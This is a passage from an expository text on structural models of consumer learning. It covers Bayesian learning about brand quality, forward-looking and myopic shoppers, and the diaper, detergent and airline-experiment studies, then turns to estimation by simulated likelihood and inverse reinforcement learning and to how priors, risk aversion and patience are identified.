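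About one consumer in ten has a first experience below about 0.23 and gives up after it, and some of the others leave after later disappointments. With a discount factor of 0.99, only about one in fifty gives up after the first use. Greater patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. The economist Michael Rothschild pointed out in 1974 that a shop testing two prices may likewise settle permanently on the less profitable one, even if it experiments in the best possible way. Later work on bandits calls this incomplete learning.

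Two consumers with the same tastes and the same prior can therefore settle permanently on different brands, even though neither has made a reasoning error. An observer who waits until their choices stop changing, and treats the brand each one settled on as their considered preference, will be wrong about one of them, no matter how much longer the observer waits.

Random tastes help a consumer who has given up on the new brand to resume learning about it. In the logit model every brand has some chance of being picked on every trip, so she will eventually buy it. A free sample, or a week when the familiar brand is out of stock, can also get her to try it. Learning this way may take a long time if she rarely buys the product, as the ketchup estimates suggest, since households in them learned almost nothing about Del Monte in 34 weeks.

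### Evidence on simpler rules

People in laboratory experiments plan ahead, but not very well. In a 2017 draft on rules for exploring, Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching review several bandit experiments whose subjects valued information but were far from the best balance between using what they knew and finding out more. They also cite a study by Houser, Keane and McCabe of a simulated career choice, in which about a third of subjects came close to the optimal plan and the rest used some rule of thumb. One possible rule is to act as if the next opportunity to learn will be the last. Gabaix and colleagues found in 2006 that this rule described people's searches better than the standard optimal model. The six-purchase calculation above used the same shortcut and was off by only one purchase.

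Lin and colleagues used diaper purchases to test whether simpler rules describe real shoppers. New parents often start with little knowledge, buy frequently and care about the result, so if any shoppers plan ahead, they should. The sample covered 3,379 purchases by 262 American households, and the researchers reserved half the households for testing predictions. A model in which parents follow Whittle's index described their choices significantly better than a myopic learning model, both in the estimation sample and among the reserved households. It did as well as the near-optimal solution, and evaluating it once took about one seventy-fourth of the time.

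The comparison could not show which forward-looking rule parents use. By the researchers' measure, Whittle's index explained 88.18% of the uncertainty in parents' choices, and a cruder version based on the Gittins index explained 88.09%. A rule that looks only one purchase ahead fitted somewhat worse than Whittle's index, but predicted the choices of households reserved for testing about equally well. When the researchers allowed for two types of household, they classified 77% as forward-looking and the rest as myopic. That share probably does not apply to other shoppers, because the sample contained only frequent buyers who never bought a store brand. The myopic model did relatively better when the researchers drew buyers at random.

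Foresight also seems to matter less for some products than for others. Erdem and Keane found that it improved the fit only modestly for detergent. Lin and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. If random moods and weekly prices strongly affect what people buy, knowing a little more about quality will seldom change a decision, so exploring is worth little. In their simulations with large shocks, myopic consumers did almost as well as optimal planners. Assuming myopia would therefore be reasonable for ice cream but risky for diapers.

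*A Heuristic Approach to Explore* (Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching, 2024) proposes a rule that requires no planning. For each brand, the consumer estimates how much she would gain from learning its true quality immediately, counting only the cases where knowing it would change her choice. She adds this "value of perfect information" to what she expects from the brand today. For the new brand in the example, it is about 0.20, the average amount by which a quality drawn from her prior would exceed 1, with shortfalls counted as zero. Adding it raises the brand's value from 0.50 to 0.70, which is still less than 1, so she would not try the brand if her tastes had no random component. With random tastes, her purchase probability rises from 0.38 to 0.43.

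The rule has no discount factor, so analysts don't have to estimate one, which is difficult. But it prescribes the same choice whether a consumer has one purchase left or a hundred. In simulations it saved a great deal of computing time and produced decent utility, though less than the strongest forward-looking rules. It fitted diaper purchases about as well as the index and the near-optimal solution. Because these three rules are so different, the purchases are poor evidence of how shoppers decide.

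### The airline experiment

In a laboratory, researchers can at least control what people have experienced. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) asked 305 people to choose among three fictitious airlines on ten routes, with ten flights on each. After every choice, participants learned only whether the flight was on time, and they earned half a cent if it was. Each airline had its own average punctuality, but its rate differed from route to route, so experience on one route was a useful but imperfect guide to the next.

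The researchers varied how far apart the airlines' average on-time rates were (20%, 50% and 80%, or 40%, 60% and 80%) and how much each airline's rate differed between routes. This gave four conditions with 76 or 77 people in each. Participants improved during each route and from one route to the next. In the easiest condition, they picked the best airline on about 0.3 more flights out of ten with each further route.

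Khosravi and colleagues then compared three kinds of planner, all using backward induction over the ten flights of a route. Even this small task has 5,005 belief states per route.

The first planner, DP (for dynamic programming), carries nothing over from one route to the next. The second, MetaDP, keeps track of 125 hypotheses about the three airlines' averages. It updates their probabilities after each route and uses all of them to plan the next. The third, BRMDP, updates the same probabilities but then draws a few hypotheses at random and plans as if there were no others. If it draws only one, it begins each route with a single guess about the airlines. That guess counts for no more than one flight's worth of evidence, so experience on the route soon outweighs it.

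The best log-likelihoods for the easiest condition are shown below. A figure closer to zero means the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people made.

| Planner | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| BRMDP, 1 draw | −5,718 |
| BRMDP, 3 draws | −5,845 |
| BRMDP, 6 draws | −5,970 |
| BRMDP, 10 draws | −6,029 |
| DP (nothing carried over) | −6,062 |
| MetaDP (all hypotheses) | −6,208 |

The single-draw planner also came first in the other three conditions and in predicting the choices of people left out of the estimation. Its advantage is consistent but small for any one choice. Across the 7,600 choices in this condition, the typical probability of the airline a participant picked was 0.47 under the single-draw planner, 0.45 under DP and 0.44 under MetaDP. Random guessing would give 0.33.

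The ideal planner (MetaDP) came last, behind even the model that assumes no learning across routes (DP), although participants clearly did learn across routes. The order of these two is less certain, because MetaDP often beat DP when the researchers changed how random errors entered the model. The single-draw planner still ranked first after those changes.

The experiment is better evidence about how people carry beliefs over than about how far ahead they plan. When the researchers shortened the planning horizon to two or five flights, the single-draw planner still fitted best, so the result neither depends on people looking ten flights ahead nor shows that they do. It does suggest one way to misread people, because someone who starts each route from a different rough guess may favour Summit to Dallas and Ascend to Miami with no change in what she wants or has seen.

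### What the wrong planning rule does to preference estimates

Suppose a forward-looking consumer has a gain from trial of 0.3 before her first purchase. In the logit model, she then buys the new brand with probability 0.45 instead of 0.38. An analyst who assumes she is myopic leaves out this gain, and so concludes that she expected a quality of 0.8 when she actually expected 0.5.

Later purchases may not reveal the mistake. The influence of the prior mean on perceived quality shrinks in proportion to the perception variance. If the gain from trial shrinks at the same rate, to 0.15 after one use and 0.06 after four, then a myopic consumer with a prior mean of 0.8 will behave exactly like the forward-looking one at every stage. Real gains from trial don't follow this pattern exactly, but they shrink as uncertainty falls. Lin and colleagues found an error of this kind in their diaper estimates.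 Parents had more reason to explore Huggies than other brands, so the myopic model overestimated how good they had thought Huggies was before trying it.

An analyst who assumes too much foresight makes the opposite error. A myopic consumer buys the new brand 38% of the time, and if the analyst credits her with a gain from trial of 0.3, her expected quality seems to be 0.2. Alternatively, the analyst may decide that she dislikes risk. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the penalty for being unsure about a brand also shrinks in proportion to the perception variance, so a risk coefficient of 0.6 would exactly cancel the curiosity she never had. A risk-neutral shopper who simply doesn't plan would appear cautious. (Telling foresight, caution and low expectations apart takes further assumptions or different data.)

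Assuming that people use a more sophisticated rule than they do can also make them seem indifferent. In the airline experiment, the models closer to the ideal planner fitted best when the researchers assumed that people chose at random more often. In a logit model, more randomness means a smaller response to every difference in quality or price. An analyst could conclude that people hardly care whether their flight is on time, when they care a good deal but choose by a simpler rule.

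## Estimating the model from purchase records

The examples so far start from a consumer's tastes and beliefs and calculate what she will buy. An analyst has to infer the tastes and beliefs from the purchases, which Rawat and Rust describe as inverting the decision rule. This is laborious when consumers are learning, because their purchases depend on experiences that nobody recorded. If consumers also plan ahead, the analyst has to solve their planning problem before calculating the probability of any choice.

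### What the records must contain

The data usually come from a panel of households that let a research firm record what they buy. For each shopping trip, the analyst needs to know which brand the household bought, if any, and the price of every brand on the shelf. If the model includes advertising, the analyst also needs to know which advertisements the household saw. It helps if new brands arrive while the panel is running, since households then differ in how well they know each brand.

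Sales totals are a poor substitute for individual purchase records. In a learning model, demand for a brand depends on how its perceived quality varies across consumers, and Ching and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly recover this variation from market shares. Researchers who have only totals must simplify, for instance by assuming that everyone has bought the same amount of each brand.

### From a single choice to a whole history

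Suppose the analyst guesses a value for every parameter: the brands' true qualities, the prior mean and variance, the experience variance, and the weights on quality, price and risk. Given a consumer's beliefs, the guess implies a probability for each purchase. For brand j on trip t it is the logit formula

P_t(j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_J)),

where v_j is the brand's expected utility now plus, for a forward-looking consumer, the discounted value of her position after buying it. Buying nothing counts as one of the J options. Once the analyst has solved the planning problem, that second part is only a number to look up, so the formula is no harder to use than in an ordinary logit model.

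The likelihood of a household's history is the probability that the model, with a given set of parameters, would produce the purchases the household made. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that make the observed histories most probable. When consumers are learning, the probability of each purchase depends on how good their earlier experiences were, which the records do not show. The analyst therefore cannot just multiply the probabilities of the separate purchases, as they could if consumers had nothing to learn.

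Suppose the myopic, risk-neutral consumer from the running example tries the new brand on her first trip and then buys the familiar brand five times in a row. The first purchase has a probability of 0.38. If her one experience of the new brand was average, she now perceives its quality as 1.0 and each later choice has a probability of one half, so the whole history has a probability of 0.0118. But such a consumer probably had an unlucky first experience. If that experience had been 0.5, she would have chosen the familiar brand with probability 0.62 each time, and the history would be three times as probable.

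The analyst therefore has to average over all the experiences she might have had:

L = ∫ P₁(x) × P₂(x) × … × P_T(x) × f(x) dx,

where x stands for the unseen experiences and f for their probability density. For this history the answer is 0.0189, which is 60% higher than the figure for an average experience. The analyst must multiply first and average afterwards, because the same experience affects all five later trips. Averaging each trip's probability separately and then multiplying would give 0.0118 again.

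Every purchase adds another unseen experience to x, and every advertisement adds an unseen message. A household with thirty purchases and twenty advertisements requires an integral in fifty dimensions, which nobody can calculate exactly. Researchers approximate it with random draws, a method called simulated maximum likelihood:

1. Guess a value for each parameter.
2. If consumers look ahead, solve their planning problem for those values.
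3. For each household, draw a complete set of experiences and advertising messages from the distributions the guess implies, and apply Bayes' rule to find what the household would have believed on each trip.
4. Calculate the probability of each purchase it actually made, given those beliefs, and multiply across trips.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many sets of draws and average the results. Take the logarithm and add up the households.
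6. Change the guess and start again, until the total stops rising.

With three draws in the example (experiences of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5), the simulated probability is 0.0167, fairly close to 0.0189. Using too few draws causes a systematic error, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. With ten random draws, the shortfall for this history is about 0.06, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of draws. Reusing the same underlying random numbers for every guess is good practice, so that the total doesn't rise just because one guess had more favorable draws than another.

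Step 2 usually takes the most computation. A search over 16 parameters may need 17 likelihood evaluations just to choose a direction, and each evaluation requires solving the planning problem again. Myopic models skip this step but still need the random draws, because the analyst does not see a myopic consumer's experiences either.

### Purchases before the records begin

Most panels start recording people who have been shopping for years. Suppose some consumers have already used the new brand four times when recording starts. Their perceptions of its quality average 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 because some had better luck than others. An analyst who assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs can explain these differences only by what happens after recording starts. Repeat buyers will seem to be responding to their latest purchases, when many of them already liked the brand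 before recording started. Economists call this the initial conditions problem, and Ching and colleagues explain that it usually exaggerates the estimated effect of past purchases on present ones.

An exact solution would average over every history that each household could have had before the sample, which is seldom feasible. Erdem and Keane had three years of purchases, so they used the first two to estimate each household's starting position and only the third to estimate the model. This works well for brands a household buys often, because a consumer's original belief matters less with each use. In the running example, it contributes only one eleventh of her perceived quality after ten uses. The method works less well for a brand she last bought long before the records begin, because two years without a purchase are little evidence of why she stopped.

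Researchers can also choose people or products with little history. The parents in the diaper study were useful partly for this reason. New brands are useful too, although a launch campaign may have shaped opinions before anyone could buy. Otherwise, researchers can estimate the spread of starting beliefs with the rest of the model, but this adds parameters and requires a further assumption about the shape of that spread.

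### The detergent study

In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Erdem and Keane applied the full procedure to liquid detergent, using data from a Nielsen panel in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, between 1986 and 1988. In the last 51 weeks, television meters also recorded the advertisements each household saw. Erdem and Keane estimated the model on those weeks, using 167 households that met criteria such as having a working meter. The households chose among seven brands, three of which entered the market during the period.

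Erdem and Keane could not estimate the weekly discount factor precisely from the purchase records. They got 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. Taken literally, this means shoppers cared slightly more about next week's detergent than this week's, but the error is large enough that they could also have been very impatient. Scanner records contain little evidence about patience because they do not show which purchases are trials. Erdem and Keane instead fixed the discount factor at 0.995 a week, or about 0.77 a year.

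They also had trouble estimating what shoppers expected of a brand before trying it, so they set the prior mean for every brand to the average true quality of all the brands. This made shoppers' expectations correct on average. They gave all brands the same prior variance because letting it differ did not significantly improve the fit.

The paper compares two learning models with the descriptive model that gives recent purchases the most weight. The descriptive model follows Guadagni and Little (1983) and also gives recent advertisements the most weight. The table shows each model's BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better.

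| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 15 | 7,531 |
| Myopic learning | 15 | 7,384 |
| Forward-looking learning | 16 | 7,378 |

Replacing the descriptive model with a myopic learning model improved the BIC by 147, and adding foresight improved it by only 6 more. The two learning models also gave similar parameter estimates and similar predictions about marketing. For detergent, then, including learning in the model mattered much more than including planning.

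The models' results differed most on advertising. In the descriptive model, advertising had no significant effect on which brand people bought. The learning models have no single coefficient for advertising, because an advertisement's effect depends on what the household already believes. The estimates implied that shoppers started with fairly firm opinions and learned much less from advertisements than from using the product. To estimate the effect on sales, Erdem and Keane simulated raising a household's weekly chance of seeing a Surf advertisement from 23% to 70%.

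Surf's market share hardly changed for about four months. Even at the higher advertising rate, a household saw only about 12 advertisements in that time, instead of 4, and each one shifted its opinion only slightly. After seven or eight months, the effect was substantial. It was much larger for a hypothetical new brand with Surf's characteristics, since households had more to learn about it.

Ching and colleagues use this result to explain why the descriptive model showed no effect from advertising. Its weighted average gives more weight to recent advertisements, but the simulated gains came from exposure accumulated over many months. A manager who relied on the descriptive model might cut the advertising budget, see no harm for a season, and conclude that the decision was right.

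The delay depends partly on how the learning model works. In that model, advertisements affect only beliefs about quality, so it could not have detected an advertisement that simply reminded people to buy Surf that week. The descriptive model could have detected such a reminder, and it showed no significant effect, so the weak short-run effect is fairly believable. The exact timing of the later rise is less certain because it comes from a simulation based on 167 households in one town.

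### Estimating without solving the planning problem

Repeating the full solution for every guess is called the nested fixed-point method. John Rust introduced it in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces engines. The "state" is everything relevant that the decision-maker knows, apart from passing shocks. In Rust's problem it is mainly the mileage since the last replacement, which the analyst can see. The full solution becomes impractical when there are many state variables, and several methods avoid it.

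Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed the best-known alternative in 1993. They pointed out that people's choices reveal how they value the future. If a company replaces the engine in 20% of buses at a certain mileage, the logit formula implies that replacement is worth 1.39 less than waiting, since log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. This difference includes all future consequences, even though the analyst has not calculated any of them.

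The analyst first estimates how often people choose each action in each state (the "conditional choice probabilities") and how the state then changes. In a common version of the second step, the analyst guesses the parameters, uses the estimates to simulate many possible futures, and adds up the utility along each path. The analyst then looks for the guess that best reproduces the observed choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that errors in estimating how states change accumulate along the simulated path. With many state variables, there may be too few observations of each state to estimate these changes well.

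*Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (Khwaja and Srivastava, 2026) presents a faster way to simulate futures. The older method simulates a complete path before updating the value of its starting point. The new method updates the value of each state it visits after a single step, using its latest estimate of the next state's value in place of the rest of the path. In a small machine-replacement problem, it matched the older method's accuracy in a tenth of the time. The paper also tests it on simulated food choices with up to 5.77 million combinations of state and action.

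*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) removes the need to estimate how states change. Its method can use a neural network to represent the value of each action. It trains the network to predict the observed choices and to keep its values consistent from one period to the next, using the state changes in the data. To fix the level of utility, the analyst must know the utility of one "anchor" action in every state. In simulations based on Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large number of states, the method matched or outperformed existing ones.

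Flexible methods of this kind usually lack reliable confidence intervals. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) supply them in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by estimating and removing the main errors that machine learning introduces. They reanalysed 731 episodes of illness among American workers from 1987 and asked what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits fell by 0.23 per episode, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.25. They had to assume the discount factor, but the estimate was almost the same with a discount factor of 0.99.

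### When the analyst cannot see the state

In their standard forms, at least, the methods of Hotz and Miller, Khwaja and Srivastava, Kang and colleagues, and van der Laan and colleagues all require the analyst to observe the state. This is reasonable for a bus's mileage and for the simulated food choices, where the state includes a person's recent salt and sugar intake, which the analyst can calculate from past orders. But a learner's state includes her perceived quality, which depends on how good her experiences were.

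Counting past purchases of the new brand does not solve the problem. Suppose two consumers in the running example have each used the new brand once. The first has only just tried it, and will choose it next time with a probability of 0.50. The second has since bought the familiar brand five times. She learned nothing from those purchases, so in the model she has no reason to change her mind. But the analyst can infer from them that her one experience was probably poor, which lowers the probability for her next trip to 0.39. An analyst who calculated a single choice probability for both consumers would be mixing people with different beliefs.

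Some extensions allow for variables the analyst cannot observe. Khwaja and Srivastava report that their method works with a well-known technique for handling hidden differences between people. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026), each market has a hidden type that stays the same throughout the data. A fixed type suits a lasting difference in taste better than a belief that changes with every use. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (2026) covers a hidden state that changes over time in a model of competing firms, but the state can take only a finite number of values. An analyst could approximate one brand's perceived quality this way, but ten possible values for each of seven detergent brands would give ten million combinations.

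For a learning model, it is usually easier to keep the random draws from simulated maximum likelihood and simplify the planning problem. John Geweke and Michael Keane do this by replacing the value of the future with a flexible polynomial in the state variables. The analyst estimates its coefficients together with the consumer's tastes. Each set of draws supplies a perceived quality to put into the polynomial, so the analyst does not need to observe beliefs. The method also does not assume that consumers plan optimally or predict the future correctly.

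Ching and colleagues point out that this flexibility has drawbacks. The discount factor is absorbed into the polynomial's coefficients and can't be estimated separately, although the analyst can still test whether shoppers consider the future at all. The method also generally needs either a variable that affects the future without affecting present utility or some direct information about present payoffs. And because the polynomial describes the future under existing conditions, it is a poor basis for predicting what shoppers would do if a supermarket permanently ended its promotions.

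Imai, Jain and Ching published a Bayesian method in 2009 that keeps the planning problem but solves it gradually. The analyst draws a long sequence of plausible parameter values and, for each draw, improves the approximate solution by one step instead of solving the problem completely. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) uses this approach. In 2011, Matthew Osborne adapted it to a learning model of detergent purchases in which tastes varied continuously between households, so the method can also handle hidden beliefs.

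Analysts may also be able to avoid calculating a likelihood. Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, simulate many datasets with different parameter values and train a neural network to estimate those values from each dataset. Its inputs are summary statistics, such as averages, rather than individual choices. In a model of consumers searching for products, this was more accurate than the usual approach and took less computation. The method should also suit learning models, since the summary statistics need not include the simulated experiences. But if the simulated consumers look ahead, the analyst must still solve their planning problem to create the training data.

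### Checks before believing the estimates

The analyst first checks whether the procedure can recover a known answer. In the running example, the analyst simulates purchases by consumers whose prior mean is 0.5 for a product whose true quality is 1.5, discards the simulated experiences, and estimates the model from the purchases alone. The simulated panel should be about as large as the real one, because a method that works on a million households can fail on 167.

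Such tests catch serious errors. In one of Khwaja and Srivastava's simulations, the true coefficient on repeating a recipe was 0.10, meaning that consumers disliked repetition. The older method, using short simulated paths, gave an average estimate of −0.05, as if they enjoyed it. The newer method gave 0.10. Simulations can also show whether confidence intervals are too narrow. In the harder of two tests by van der Laan and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 2,500 simulated histories and 94% of the time with 10,000. However, the simulated people follow the model exactly, so passing these tests is no evidence that real people do.

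Prediction outside the sample tests that more directly. In one such test, the detergent models predicted new data better than the flexible descriptive models did. Leaving some households out of the estimation, as the diaper study did, shows whether the estimates apply to similar people in similar conditions. A harder test is to estimate the model on data from before a brand launch or a large change in advertising, then predict purchases afterwards. This is closer to how firms and governments want to use structural models, and a model that only summarises buying habits is more likely to fail it.

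Even good predictions may not show which of the model's assumptions are right, so the analyst should also vary the prior. Suppose an analyst of the running example follows the detergent study and sets the prior mean to the average quality of the two brands, which is 1.25. Consumers actually expect only 0.5, and just 38% of them choose the new brand at first. The analyst's model can still match that low share if it treats consumers as risk-averse. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a coefficient of 1.5 produces exactly the same purchase probabilities as the true prior does for a risk-neutral consumer, before the first use and after every use. The wrong model would therefore fit exactly as well as the true one, in the sample and outside it, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that risk-neutral consumers are considerably risk-averse.

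Analysts can therefore check the prior by re-estimating the model with other plausible prior means and reporting how much the other parameters change. In the detergent study, for example, the estimated risk aversion could partly reflect low expectations of unfamiliar brands. The utility function there is slightly different, so the two explanations would not match exactly, but re-estimating the model with a lower prior mean would show how much of the risk aversion remained. The analyst's assumption about how hidden variables change can also be wrong. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025) develops a framework for such cases, but its main example is a hidden variable that changes independently of people's choices, whereas consumers' beliefs change because of their choices.

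## Separating tastes from beliefs, risk aversion and patience

An analyst who assumes the wrong prior mean for consumers can mistake their pessimism for risk aversion, and in a simple learning model even unlimited purchase records would not reveal the mistake. Economists call this a lack of identification. A type of data identifies a parameter if an unlimited amount of it, combined with the analyst's stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for that parameter.

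Ching and colleagues warn that economists use the word "identification" in more than one way. Most often, economists take a model as given and ask whether its parameters have unique values. For example, they might assume that consumers are Bayesian and signals are normal, then ask whether only one risk coefficient fits. A more demanding approach is to drop some of the functional forms and ask what can still be determined from the data. Some part of the model always has to stay fixed, so even results that economists call "non-parametric" rest on assumptions. A parameter can also have a unique value in theory and yet be almost impossible to estimate, because very different values fit a sample of realistic size nearly as well. Michael Keane called this "fragile identification" in 1992.

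### Why choices alone do not reveal rewards

John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that observed choices in dynamic discrete choice models cannot determine people's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. Even if the analyst knows people's beliefs, every discount factor fits the choices perfectly with a suitable set of rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) gives a short proof that works backward from the last period.

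A two-day example shows how the proof works. Suppose people choose each day between their old keyboard layout and a new one, which feels awkward until they have used it for a day. On the first day, 45% choose the new layout. On the second day, 62% of those people choose it again, and 38% of the others try it.

Nobody in the example cares about a third day, so the second-day shares reveal utilities directly. Compared with the old layout, the new one is worth 0.5 more to people who have used it and 0.5 less to people who haven't. In the logit model, the expected value of choosing between options worth 0 and u is log(1 + e^u), plus a constant. Having used the new layout therefore makes the second day worth 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.5 more. The first-day share of 45% implies a value difference of −0.2, which must equal the new layout's first-day utility plus the discount factor times 0.5. That is one equation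 with two unknowns:

| Discount factor | First-day utility of the new layout | Predicted first-day share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 0.6 | −0.50 | 45% |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 45% |

With more days, the analyst repeats the last step for each earlier day and always finds utilities that fit.

The problem is larger when the analyst doesn't know people's beliefs either. With ten possible states and two actions, choices give the analyst only ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. There are twenty unknown rewards, and beliefs about how each action changes the state add another 180 unknowns.

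Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of rewards that produce the same behaviour. If r(s, a) is the true reward for action a in state s, then for any function h of the state, the reward

r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

leads to exactly the same choices, where s′ is the next state and β the discount factor. One member of the family is simply the logarithm of the observed choice probability. An analyst can use it to "explain" anyone's behaviour perfectly without having learned anything about what they want.

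These rewards stop being interchangeable when circumstances change. Suppose a forward-looking consumer has a gain from trial of 0.3 and so buys the new brand with probability 0.45. A myopic consumer who gets 0.3 units of pleasure from novelty would do the same. If the maker then announces that it will discontinue the brand after this week, the forward-looking consumer has nothing to gain from learning about it, so her probability of buying falls to 0.38, while the myopic consumer's stays at 0.45. Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, though, so analysts can sometimes answer a policy question without knowing which reward is right.

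### What analysts assume instead

To recover rewards, an analyst usually assumes all of the following:

- **The distribution of the random part of utility.** This is normally the Gumbel distribution behind the logit formula.
- **The discount factor.** Most studies fix it at a conventional value.
- **People's beliefs about how the state will change.** Analysts usually assume that these match the actual probabilities.
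- **Something about the level of rewards.** Either the reward follows a formula with few parameters, or the analyst knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state.

The anchor is necessary because choices reveal only differences in value, but a wrong anchor can spoil predictions even when the model fits perfectly. For example, researchers who see only a firm's decisions about whether to close a shop cannot separate the cost of opening, the cost of staying open and the price the firm would get for the fittings when it leaves. They often set that price to zero. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, note that this can affect predictions about what firms would do under a new policy.

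An observer can replace some of these assumptions by watching the same people in a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that choices reveal rewards up to a constant if the observer sees the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the discontinued-brand example, the announcement creates a second environment like this. The observer would still have to know that the person's rewards were the same in both environments and that she understood what had changed.

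### What experienced and inexperienced consumers reveal

Learning models assume functional forms for utility and beliefs, so the general negative result doesn't apply to them directly. Ching and colleagues explain how purchase records could identify the parameters of the Erdem and Keane model. Consumers who know every brand well have nothing left to learn, so their choices reveal how much they care about price and how much more they value one brand than another. Priors, signal noise and patience don't affect fully informed consumers, so their choices contain no information about these parameters. Their choices don't reveal risk aversion either, because the analyst can't distinguish it from the scale of the quality measure. The analyst has to estimate all four from the choices of less experienced consumers.

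In the running example, the new brand's share implies an advantage of 0.5 among fully informed consumers and a disadvantage of 0.5 among first-time buyers. If the first-time buyers are risk-neutral and myopic, their prior mean must be 1 unit below the true quality. After one average use the share is 50%, so half of the gap has closed. The fraction of the gap that remains after N uses is

1 / (1 + N × s₀/v),

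which equals one half after one use only if the prior variance s₀ and the experience variance v are equal.

This gives the ratio of the two variances but not their size. If both were 4 instead of 1, average perceived quality would follow the same path. But after one use, the standard deviation of perceived quality across consumers would be 1 instead of 0.5, and some consumers would return to the brand much more often than others. The analyst can therefore estimate the size of the variances from how much repeat buying varies across consumers, provided that consumers don't also differ in their tastes.

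The argument requires enough well-informed consumers, and heavy users of a brand are not a random sample. Suppose everyone in the example uses the new brand on the first trip, and half buy it again on the second. The quality of the first experience averages about 1.74 for the repeat buyers and 1.26 for everyone else, although the brand delivers 1.5 on average. An analyst who studied only the repeat buyers would overrate the brand. Maximum likelihood corrects for this, but how well it does so depends on how accurate the assumed distribution of experiences is.

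The tastes of consumers who stopped buying early are harder to infer. If tastes have no random component, even a consumer who plans perfectly may abandon a better brand after a bad start. Suppose the new brand's true quality is 1.5 for Dora but 0 for Eve. Both start with the usual prior, have a first experience of −0.2, and now perceive the brand's quality as 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.95, neither buys it again. Their records will stay identical, so the analyst's view of each woman's taste depends entirely on the model's assumptions about how tastes vary in the population.

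Ching and colleagues describe the informative households as those who have effectively stopped learning and whose choices are therefore stable. But Dora's choices are also stable, after a single use. An analyst should therefore judge a consumer's experience by how often she has used each brand, not by how stable her choices are. Very few people may have enough experience with an unpopular brand, such as Del Monte in the ketchup study.

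### Pessimism and caution can look the same

Even when every consumer keeps buying and everyone has the same tastes, purchases may not separate low expectations from dislike of uncertainty. Consider a myopic consumer who values a brand at its perceived quality minus r times her perception variance. (This r is half the coefficient of constant absolute risk aversion used earlier.) Substituting the formula for perceived quality gives the brand's value to her after N uses:

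m_N − r × s_N = s_N × [(m₀ − r × s₀)/s₀ + (x₁ + … + x_N)/v].

The prior mean m₀ and the risk coefficient r appear only in the combination m₀ − r × s₀, because experience reduces the weight on the prior and the penalty for uncertainty at the same rate. Any two consumers with the same value of this combination will therefore make the same choices.

Suppose Paula is pessimistic but indifferent to risk, with a prior mean of 0.5 and r = 0. Cora is cautious, with r = 1, but her prior mean is 1.5, which is exactly right. Both have a prior variance of 1, and their experiences are average:

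| Past uses | Paula's perceived quality | Cora's perceived quality | Cora's penalty for uncertainty | Value to either of them | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.60 |

Paula buys more often as she discovers that the brand is better than she thought. Cora knew all along how good it was likely to be, and buys more often as she becomes surer of it. Their buying patterns match whether their experiences with the brand are lucky, unlucky or average. They also match when the two see advertisements, because advertisements reduce the perception variance and the weight on the prior together.

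For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. A free sample of average quality would raise either woman's probability of buying to 0.50, and proof that the quality is 1.5 would raise it to 0.62. But if the maker could halve their prior variance without changing the quality they expect, perhaps by publishing the results of its quality checks, Cora's first-purchase probability would rise from 0.38 to 0.50, while Paula's would not change.

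Ching and colleagues argue that comparing consumers with different perception variances identifies risk aversion. In this simple model, that works only if the analyst knows the prior mean. Erdem and Keane found the prior mean hard to estimate, as one would expect if their data came close to this case, so they had to fix it by assumption.

An analyst could tell the two women apart if they look ahead when they choose. Suppose tastes have no random component and each woman considers trying the brand once. Each would give up 0.5 on that purchase. Paula expects to gain 0.10 on each later purchase, as calculated earlier, so she needs at least six later purchases to make the trial worthwhile. Cora expects her perceived quality to average 1.5 after the trial and her penalty to fall to 0.5. The brand would then be worth as much to her on average as the familiar one, with a good chance of being worth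 more. Her expected gain is 0.28 per purchase, so she needs only two. An analyst who saw people try brands that they could buy only three or four more times would have evidence of caution and high expectations.

To use that evidence, however, the analyst has to know how patient people are. A consumer who tries the brand and expects to go on buying indefinitely could be either Paula with a discount factor of 0.9 or Cora with a discount factor of 0.7.

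Differences in prior variance could also help. Suppose people in another town expect the same quality on average but have a prior variance of 0.5. If they resemble Paula, they will start with the same purchase probability of 0.38, but if they resemble Cora, they will start at 0.50. The analyst can check that their prior variance is lower, because their first use will move their perceived quality only a third of the way towards what they experienced, instead of half. The comparison still depends on expectations being the same in both towns. Asking people what they expect would be more direct, if their answers are reliable.

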